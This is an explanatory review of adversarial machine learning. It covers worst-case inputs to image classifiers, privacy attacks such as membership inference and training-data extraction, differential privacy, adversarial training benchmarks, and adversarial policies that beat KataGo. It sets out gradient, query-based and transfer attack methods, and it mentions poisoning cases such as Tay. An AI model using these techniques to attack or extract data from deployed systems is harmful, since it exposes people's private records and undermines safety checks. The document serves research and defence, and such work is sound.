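# Worst-case inputs to deep networks and what they mean for privacy and safety

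## Average performance, worst-case inputs and private training data

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks read road signs, filter spam, match faces and write text, and they are usually right on ordinary inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered to make the network get it wrong. One example is a photograph of a stop sign with changes too faint for a person to see, which the network labels as a speed limit sign. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such inputs, along with other attacks that exploit the way these systems learn from data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) put the field's literature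 at more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

Some of these attacks target the training data instead. A network's weights carry traces of the examples it was trained on, and an outsider can sometimes work out that a particular person's record was among them, or even recover parts of that record. Ordinary testing measures how a network does on average, so it is a poor way to find either these leaks or the wrong answers that other attacks cause.

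### Average risk and adversarial risk

Training a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into classes) starts with a set of examples labeled with the right answers. A loss function turns each of the network's answers into a number, near zero when the answer matches the label and larger the further off it is. The training algorithm then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss on the training set. But the developers want a low loss on inputs outside that set. *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), describes the usual check, which is to measure accuracy on a test set that shares no examples with the training set.

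Behind both steps stands a quantity that nobody can compute exactly, the average risk:

E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input (for a photograph, the list of its pixel values), y is its correct label, and f(x) is the network's answer. E is the average over pairs of x and y drawn at random from the source of the data, which includes photographs that could have been collected but weren't. Training lowers the average loss on the available examples, but this doesn't guarantee a low loss on others. Testing estimates the average over the whole source from a fresh sample. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average risk is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate.

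Test accuracy is a very good estimate of average-case performance. If a network gets 95% of 10,000 test images right, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so its true accuracy on images drawn at random from the same source is almost certainly between 94% and 96%. This estimate doesn't cover inputs that someone has deliberately searched for.

For that case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a second quantity beside the first, the adversarial risk:

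E[max over allowed x' of loss(f(x'), y)]

The new symbol x' is an altered version of x. For each x, the attacker may pick any x' from an allowed set, and "max" takes the highest loss over that set. The set usually contains every input within a distance ε_adv of x, where ε_adv is called the perturbation budget. A common measure of distance for images is the largest change to any single pixel. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than 8 steps. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that such a small change does not turn a cat into a dog.

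A network's adversarial error can reach 100% even when its average error is low. Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but for each of those 950 it mislabels at least one altered version within the budget. Its average error is 5% and its adversarial error is 100%. Measuring only the average error would not detect this weakness. Mądry and colleagues report that training for low average risk often produces networks that have it.

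The adversarial risk is also much harder to measure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random draws are often enough to estimate an average, but there is no such shortcut for a maximum. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails, but an adversary trying to cause the failure may find it quickly. In practice, researchers use an algorithm to search for a bad x'. Because the true maximum may be worse than anything the search finds, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

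The adversarial risk is still partly an average, because it takes the worst alteration of each photograph and then averages over the photographs. If a network has an adversarial error of 2%, its failures might be spread evenly across all kinds of photographs, or they might include every picture of one rare road sign. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to anyone who relies on that sign.

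### What an attacker chooses, knows and can do

In the formulas above, the model is already trained and its weights are fixed, so the attacker controls only the input. Researchers call this evasion when the attacker wants the model to output a wrong label.

An attacker who wants private information can also choose whom to target, without needing to alter anything. The target might be a neighbour, an employee, or whichever record looks easiest to expose, and the attacker tries to find out what the model reveals about it. Averages can mislead here too. If a model exposes one record in a thousand completely and the rest not at all, the average exposure is only 0.1%. Under the heading "Just a Few", *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) allows that protecting most people but not all may be a defensible social judgment based on costs and benefits, but notes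 that the outliers may be exactly the people for whom privacy matters most.

Anyone who can add examples to a model's training set can influence its weights. This is called poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues list real cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay updated itself on what people wrote to it, and users poisoned it within 24 hours of its release on Twitter in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. Poisoning can also help privacy attacks, because planting suitable examples can make it easier to infer facts about the rest of the training set.

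The claim that a network "is robust" or "is private" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, because an attacker with no limits can swap the photograph for a different one. The right limits depend on the task. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to pass it as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake. The altered program must still do its damage but doesn't have to resemble the original, so a limit on the size of the change is the wrong constraint for malware.

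Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that threat models restricting an attacker to small changes are highly limited, even for images, and do not match real threats very well. They argue for using these models because the limits on the attacker are precise enough to test, and because a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker. However, a network that withstands tiny changes may still fail against a less constrained attacker.

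The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the attacker's capabilities. With white-box access, the attacker knows the weights and can calculate exactly how the output responds to any change in the input. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. The service may return a probability for every class or only the winning label, and it may cap the number of queries. Definitions of "white-box" vary. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and call everything between that and black-box access grey-box. Papernot and colleagues count an attacker with only some inside information as white-box. The stricter definition would be odd for privacy, because an attacker who already has the training data has little private information left to extract.

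Carlini and colleagues argue for testing defences against an attacker who knows everything, even though black-box attacks are more practical. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a standard rule in cryptography, which is to assume that the adversary knows how the defence works because it will not stay secret. A defence that survives a proper white-box attack also survives a black-box one, but surviving a black-box attack does not show that it would survive a white-box one. Attackers may also have the model's weights, since some developers publish them. Even without the weights, an attacker with enough queries can sometimes build a copy that behaves much like the original and study that instead.

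### Three attacks on training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has all or most of the record, but membership alone can reveal sensitive information. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that a colleague's record was included reveals the colleague's diagnosis. Dwork and Roth describe a similar attack that involved no neural network. Researchers showed that published averages from genetic studies, together with one person's DNA, could reveal whether that person was in the patient group. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then closed public access to such averages from the studies they fund.

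A trained network can reveal whether a record was in its training data because training lowers the loss on the training examples in particular. An unusually low loss on a record is therefore a clue that the network was trained on it.

Training-data extraction means getting a generative model to output text or images from its training data. The attacker doesn't need to have the record beforehand, since the goal is to obtain it. Vassilev and colleagues describe language models that complete a passage about a person with an email address, phone number or location from the training text. If someone posted their phone number on a forum and later deleted the page, a model trained on that page might still reveal the number to a stranger. The same models may also attach a real address to the wrong person, which is a different harm.

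Model inversion uses a classifier to reconstruct recognisable features of a class it learned to label. The harm depends on what the classes are. If the class is "cat", the attacker recovers a generic cat, which harms nobody. If a company trains a door-entry system with one class per employee, the attacker recovers a likeness of an employee's face, and an outsider who had only a name now has some idea of whom to look for. Vassilev and colleagues stress that such attacks produce images similar in content to the training images but cannot directly recover those images. A successful inversion therefore does not by itself prove that the network has stored any particular photograph.

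### Differential privacy

All of these are attacks, and a model that resists every known attack may still fall to the next one. Differential privacy is an attempt to get ahead of that with a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the distribution of a training algorithm's output. Dwork and Roth define it by an inequality, which for a training algorithm M reads:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D') in S] + δ

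D and D' are two training sets that differ in one record: yours is in one of them and missing from the other. M(D) is the model that comes out when the algorithm runs on D. The algorithm has to involve chance, so the same data can yield different models, and P is the probability over that chance. S is any set of possible outcomes, for instance all the models that would lead a certain attacker to conclude that your record was in the data. In words: whatever outcome you are afraid of, including your record makes it at most e^ε times as likely as leaving it out, plus a small allowance δ. The inequality must hold for every such pair of training sets, either way round, and for every S. It is a statement about the worst case, with no averaging over records. (This ε has nothing to do with the perturbation budget ε_adv. The two literatures happened to settle on the same letter.)

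A survey method from the social sciences illustrates the inequality. Researchers ask people whether they have done something illegal, and each person privately flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails, whatever the truth is. A guilty person says yes with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3, which makes ε about 1.1, and δ is 0. No single answer proves much, but with thousands of answers the analyst can subtract the expected noise and estimate the true rate.

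Dwork and Roth want the allowance δ to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Suppose an algorithm publishes each record in full with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0, the strictest setting, but if δ is one in a million and the database holds a million people, it exposes one person on average.

*An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) puts the same guarantee in terms of the errors that any test of membership must make:

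e^ε × (false alarm rate) + (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ

and likewise with the two rates exchanged. Say that ε is 1, δ is negligible, and the attacker will tolerate false accusations in 1% of cases. The miss rate is then at least 97.3%, so the attacker spots a true member at most 2.7% of the time, where blind guessing would manage 1%. At ε = 5 the same attacker might succeed up to 99.3% of the time for all that the guarantee rules out. And it makes no difference whether the access is white-box or black-box. The weights are themselves the output that the inequality covers, and no calculation on them afterwards, however clever, can weaken it.

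Small values of ε reduce accuracy, so practitioners often use larger values, which give weaker guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census release, which used ε = 19.61. That makes e^ε about 330 million, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The actual leakage may be far lower, since the mathematical analysis is often pessimistic, but evidence for that has to come from something other than the bound.

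Even a small ε does not protect people from every harm. In Dwork and Roth's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that you smoke may then raise your premium. This does not count as a leak under differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without your data. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. With δ = 0, the limit for a group of k records is kε, so if a face classifier trains on twenty photographs of one employee and ε is 1 per photograph, the limit for the employee is 20.

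Adversarial training, the standard defense against adversarial examples, trains the network on inputs altered to raise its error. The network then has to fit each training example, and the inputs close to it, more thoroughly, and membership inference exploits a closer fit to particular examples. So which failures of safety and privacy does average performance hide, and does fixing one kind worsen the other?

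## How adversarial inputs are found and why networks have them

An attacker who has the weights of an image classifier can find adversarial examples with much the same calculation that trained it. Training uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels of a photograph, and slightly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

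### From one step to many

The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε_adv × sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 where a brighter pixel would raise the loss and −1 where a darker one would. Every pixel then changes by the full perturbation budget. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker gains nothing by changing a less important pixel by a smaller amount, because that doesn't allow a larger change to any other pixel.

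Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They let each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable. One network they tested was of a type that misclassified fewer than 1% of unaltered digits. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

A linear classifier shows how changes too faint to see can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose it multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results into a score, and answers "cat" when the score is positive. If the attacker changes each of the d inputs by ε_adv, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

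ε_adv × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the budget is 8/255 (about 0.031) per input, and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. Changing one input can then move the score by only about 0.0006. But the absolute values of the weights sum to 61.4, so changing all the inputs together can move it by 1.93. An image with a score of 1.5 can therefore drop to −0.43, and the classifier no longer labels it "cat".

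Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down by 8/255, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.035. The attack moves it 55 times as far. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is 3,072 here. For a linear classifier, the sign method finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, and the error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

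A deep network is not linear, so the gradient at the original photograph is only a local guide and may mislead once the pixels have moved. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used in their work on adversarial risk, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

x_next = proj(x_now + α × sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x_now), y)))

Here α is the step size, and proj, the projection, returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. It may climb to 108, but if the next step takes it to 110, the projection puts it back at 108. A pixel that starts at 3 can't go below 0, since the result has to be a valid image. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget. (The attack climbs the loss, despite its name, which comes from treating this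 as descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. It depends on the attack used, because a stronger search finds more errors. Most researchers now report it against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two refined versions of projected gradient descent. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scored 51.31% against 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.43% against AutoAttack.

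Networks with no defence usually have zero accuracy under attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes a face classifier with a test accuracy of 95.8%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, it classified none of 1,024 faces correctly.

### Other ways to search

The two gradient methods fix a budget and look for the highest loss inside it. An attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, which *AdaGAT* (2025) credits with starting a family of optimisation-based attacks, looks instead for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. In its simplest form it minimises

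‖δ‖² + c × max(0, Z_right − Z_wrong)

where δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖² is the sum of its squares, Z_right is the network's raw score for the correct class, and Z_wrong is the highest raw score among the other classes. The second term falls to zero once a wrong class catches up with the right one, and from then on only the size of the change counts. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too small, the search leaves the image nearly as it was and the network stays right. If it is too large, the change comes out bigger than it needs to be. So Carlini and Wagner repeat the search with different values of c and home in on the smallest one that works. The result for each image is a distance, which is more informative than a pass or fail at one budget, although a better search might still find a shorter one.

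An attacker without the weights can't compute a gradient, but if the service returns probabilities, they can alter part of the image, check whether the probability of the correct class has fallen, and keep the alteration if it has. Square, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, does this with square patches, and *LipShiFT* (2025) describes it as query-efficient. On its own, Square cut the face classifier's accuracy from 95.8% to 0.2%, so keeping the weights secret would have done little to protect that network.

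The search is harder when the service returns only the winning label, because most small changes don't change the label and so give the attacker no information. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) gets around this with a search that starts from an image the network already labels wrongly, such as random noise or a picture of something else. The search moves that image toward the original photograph in small random steps and rejects any step that makes the label correct. After many thousands of queries, the image looks like the original but still gets the wrong label. A cap on queries therefore hinders this attack far more than it hinders one with access to the gradient.

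The attacker can also build the example on a different network. Networks with different designs, or networks trained on different parts of the data, often make the same mistake on the same altered image, which researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore train a substitute, attack it with gradients and submit the results to the real target. Transferred examples are usually less effective than examples made on the target itself. When Goodfellow and colleagues made examples on a network they had trained to resist the sign method, an ordinary network got 40.9% of them wrong, compared with 89.4% of the examples made on the ordinary network itself. But transfer sometimes succeeds where a direct search fails. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes a network with an unusual final block that had 71.28% accuracy against AutoAttack. Adding examples made on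 the more conventional network it was based on lowered its accuracy to 64.20%.

Searching for adversarial text is slower and more likely to fail than searching for adversarial images. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but no token lies 1% of the way from "cheap" to "free". The attacker can still compute a gradient, because the network turns each token into a list of numbers, but a small change to those numbers gives a list that doesn't match any token. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to guess which swaps might work, and has to run the model to check each one. Twenty tokens from a list of 50,000 can form about 10^94 sequences, too many to check them all. Text also has no obvious perturbation budget, since adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence. The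 difficulty of the search doesn't mean that harmful inputs are rare.

### Why small changes work

Researchers at first suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were extremely nonlinear and fitted too closely to their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are vulnerable because they are almost linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, but in an almost linear network many tiny changes to the input add up, as in the cat example. This explains why a one-step attack succeeds and why plain linear classifiers are vulnerable too. It also offers a reason why attacks transfer between networks. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so changing the input in the same direction causes errors in all of them. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial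 Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation.

This explanation has not held up well as a complete account. Having many inputs gives the attacker more values to change, but it can also give the classifier more evidence for the right answer, so the number of inputs alone doesn't make a network vulnerable. The size of the score also matters. In the cat example it was 1.5, and a score of 15 would have been harder to overturn.

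*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible inputs divides into regions and the output is an exact linear function of the input within each one. If the linear assumption held exactly, a photograph and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. It concludes that the assumption is false, which may be too strong, since a function made of many slightly different linear pieces can still rise in nearly a straight line.

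The linear account has a harder time explaining the results of training networks against the one-step attack. Such training can end in catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the one-step attack and little else. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 84.89% ordinary accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy against AutoAttack for networks trained this way at 8/255. If near-linearity were the whole cause, a network that resists the one-step attack should also resist the others.

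*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features in the image data. These are patterns that predict the right label but that a small change, often invisible to people, can reverse. Training favours anything that predicts the label, so a network learns these patterns along with features such as ears and wheels, and an attacker can then reverse the non-robust patterns.

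"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. For each training image, the researchers chose a new class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with obvious pictures of cats labelled "truck". The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network classified 63% of the test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

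Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned from faint visible traces of the new class left by the alterations. They gave each class one fixed replacement, so that every cat, for example, was labeled "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero. The network scored 44%, so much of its accuracy must have come from what it learned from the faint alterations, which also worked on real photographs.

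This explanation predicts transfer, because networks trained on similar data will pick up similar patterns. It also predicts that robust networks should be less accurate on ordinary inputs, because they have to ignore patterns that are useful on average. But it does not cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built altered images that fool the target network but don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the real classes, so at least some errors are specific to a single network. Nobody has a good independent description of non-robust features. Researchers mostly identify them by attacking a network and seeing what changes, which makes the theory hard to test on a new data set in advance.

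Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many training examples robustness requires in a simple mathematical case with two classes, where each input is the average for its class plus a lot of random noise. For a suitable amount of noise, a single training example is enough for high ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for high robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input, whatever the learning method.

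The sum of absolute weights in the cat example helps explain the difference. Weights learned from one noisy example are right on average, but each contains a large random error. On an ordinary input these errors mostly cancel, as the coin flips did. The attacker changes each value in the input according to the sign of its weight, so the errors add up instead. More training examples shrink the errors until the attacker can no longer gain enough from them.

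If this carries over to real images, robust networks should do much worse on new images than on their training images, and extra data should help. Schmidt and colleagues found such a gap on CIFAR-10, where a robust network withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained one network design on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a generative model. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with only real images and 73.77% with 90% generated images. But ordinary accuracy rose about as much, from 77.16% to 94.40%, so this comparison doesn't show that a lack of data limited robustness in particular.

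The square-root result also depends on the kind of data. In another case that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, where each input value is either on or off, a simple thresholding step removes most of the need for extra examples. A shortage of data also explains only why robust networks are hard to learn. The other two theories are meant to explain why ordinary training settles on networks that fail so close to ordinary images.

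### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the adversarial risk:

min over weights of E[max over allowed x' of loss(f(x'), y)]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. For each batch of images, the training algorithm approximates the maximum by running projected gradient descent against the current network, commonly with 10 steps of size 2/255 and a total change limit of 8/255. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs a new attack because the updated weights have different weak points.

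Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that took less computation, in which half of the loss came from ordinary images and half from one-step adversarial examples. On MNIST this cut the error under the sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. A control network trained on images with random noise of the same size had an error of 86.2% under attack, so nearly all of the benefit came from searching for bad inputs. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images. But when the adversarially trained network got an altered digit wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

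Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still count adversarial training among the most effective defences on standard benchmarks, but it takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a 10-step attack makes each training step use nine times the compute of an ordinary one, and their best network also needed 300 million generated images. One-step training avoids most of the compute used by the attack but risks catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a one-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of its four runs collapsed, and it reached 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step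 method did better in the same comparison, and it used several times the compute.

On harder tasks than MNIST, robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with standardly trained ones. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks, a standard result existed for exactly the same design, and the robust versions were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate. The same kind of comparison gave a gap of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the budget was only 4/255. Bunzel took the standard figures from published work and did not retrain the networks, so some of each gap may come from other differences in training.

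Developers can try to adjust the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy. A popular loss function called TRADES has a setting for how much weight adversarial examples get. In theory, a higher setting increases robustness and lowers ordinary accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy also fell, from 71.22% to 70.69%. Adversarial training can also make membership inference easier, an effect that neither kind of accuracy measures.

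### How robust the best image classifiers are

CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 is the most popular test of robustness, and researchers have worked on it for most of a decade. The figures below are percentages of test images.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, on RobustBench | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, on RobustBench | 87.14 | 44.04 |
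| Bartoldson and colleagues, on RobustBench | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Wu and colleagues, own test | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| People, estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues | – | 90.46 |

The best robust accuracy in 2026 is about 74% to 75%. Networks at that level still misclassify roughly one image in four when each can be changed by at most 8 brightness steps, while the best standardly trained networks get 99.5% of unaltered images right. Bartoldson and colleagues hold first place on the RobustBench leaderboard with 73.71%. Another entry scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design cut that to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues report 74.97%, but from their own AutoAttack run, and the result isn't on the leaderboard. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard's newest network in mid-2026 dated from 2024. Huang and colleagues report further gains from training the classifier to match the internal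 representations of an image generator.

Bartoldson and colleagues also studied how much more computing power could raise robust accuracy. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data, fitted curves to the results, and extended them. The curves levelled off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and computation. The team estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for their best network, and every network in the fit belonged to one family of designs, so the estimate is at most a rough guide to that family.

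The human accuracy of 90.46% also needs careful interpretation. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team classify the 2,629 altered test images that their best network got wrong. On average, the three got about 64% right. The 90.46% figure assumes that people would have got all of the remaining 7,371 images right. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed for human eyes might well fool people more often, so 90.46% is not a worst-case accuracy for people in the sense that 73.71% is for the network.

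The exercise shows that some of the test images no longer match their labels. The definition of adversarial risk assumes that a small change does not turn a cat into a dog. Against a robust network it sometimes does, because faint patterns no longer work and the attack instead adds visible parts of another animal. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they showed either no clear object or one from the wrong class. Without those images, their network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

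## Why good average performance does not bound the worst case

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 queries, picked at random from the kind that users send, and finds no failures. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may just be too small for 10,000 queries to reveal. If each query fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time solves

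(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a model passes all n tests, its failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion similar queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. To lower the bound on the failure rate to one in a billion queries, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

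Even this bound holds only if later queries come from the same source as the tests. Suppose a company's model fails on half of all queries in a language that accounts for one query in 100,000. Its overall failure rate is one in 200,000, and 10,000 random tests will find no failures about 95% of the time. The company then launches in a country where people speak that language, and the language's share of queries grows to 2%. The failure rate is now 1%, more than 30 times the bound, although the model hasn't changed.

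A low average failure rate does not limit how often a model fails against an attacker, who can find a single failing query, for instance by gradient search, and send it every time.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go is a favourable setting for testing whether a strong enough system has few failures left to find. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so it always trained against an opponent that was trying to win, and an idealised version of this training provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. An attacker can also do much less than in image classification, because it can only place a legal stone or pass.

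In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but did not use its weights.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It steered games into positions where KataGo passed too early and lost on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule against early passing to KataGo, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

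They repeated the training against the patched program, and the second adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

Look-ahead made the attack harder but did not stop it. KataGo's search is measured in "visits" per move, and at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

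Human amateurs beat the adversary, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo rather than from better play. A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally never beat either program.

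Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited either weakness before. Their games amounted to a very large test, but people who are trying to play well rarely produce the positions that the adversary aims for.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested that defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the second, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional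 network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge.

For each defence, they could train an adversary that beat it at some superhuman or top-human level of search:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
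| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

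The 91% came from an attack unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table used rings, which differed in size and in the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on some of them did not carry over well to the rest.

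The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the final program beat every earlier adversary, and the new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won almost none at 4,096. But that adversary had used less than 5% of the program's training compute, and the one that won 42% at 65,536 visits had used 26%. Tseng and colleagues think that training against many more attacks might eventually work. Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so they suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates are a poor guide to how often attacks on other systems would succeed. They are still enough to disprove the general claim that a system with superhuman average performance will also perform well in the worst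 case.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

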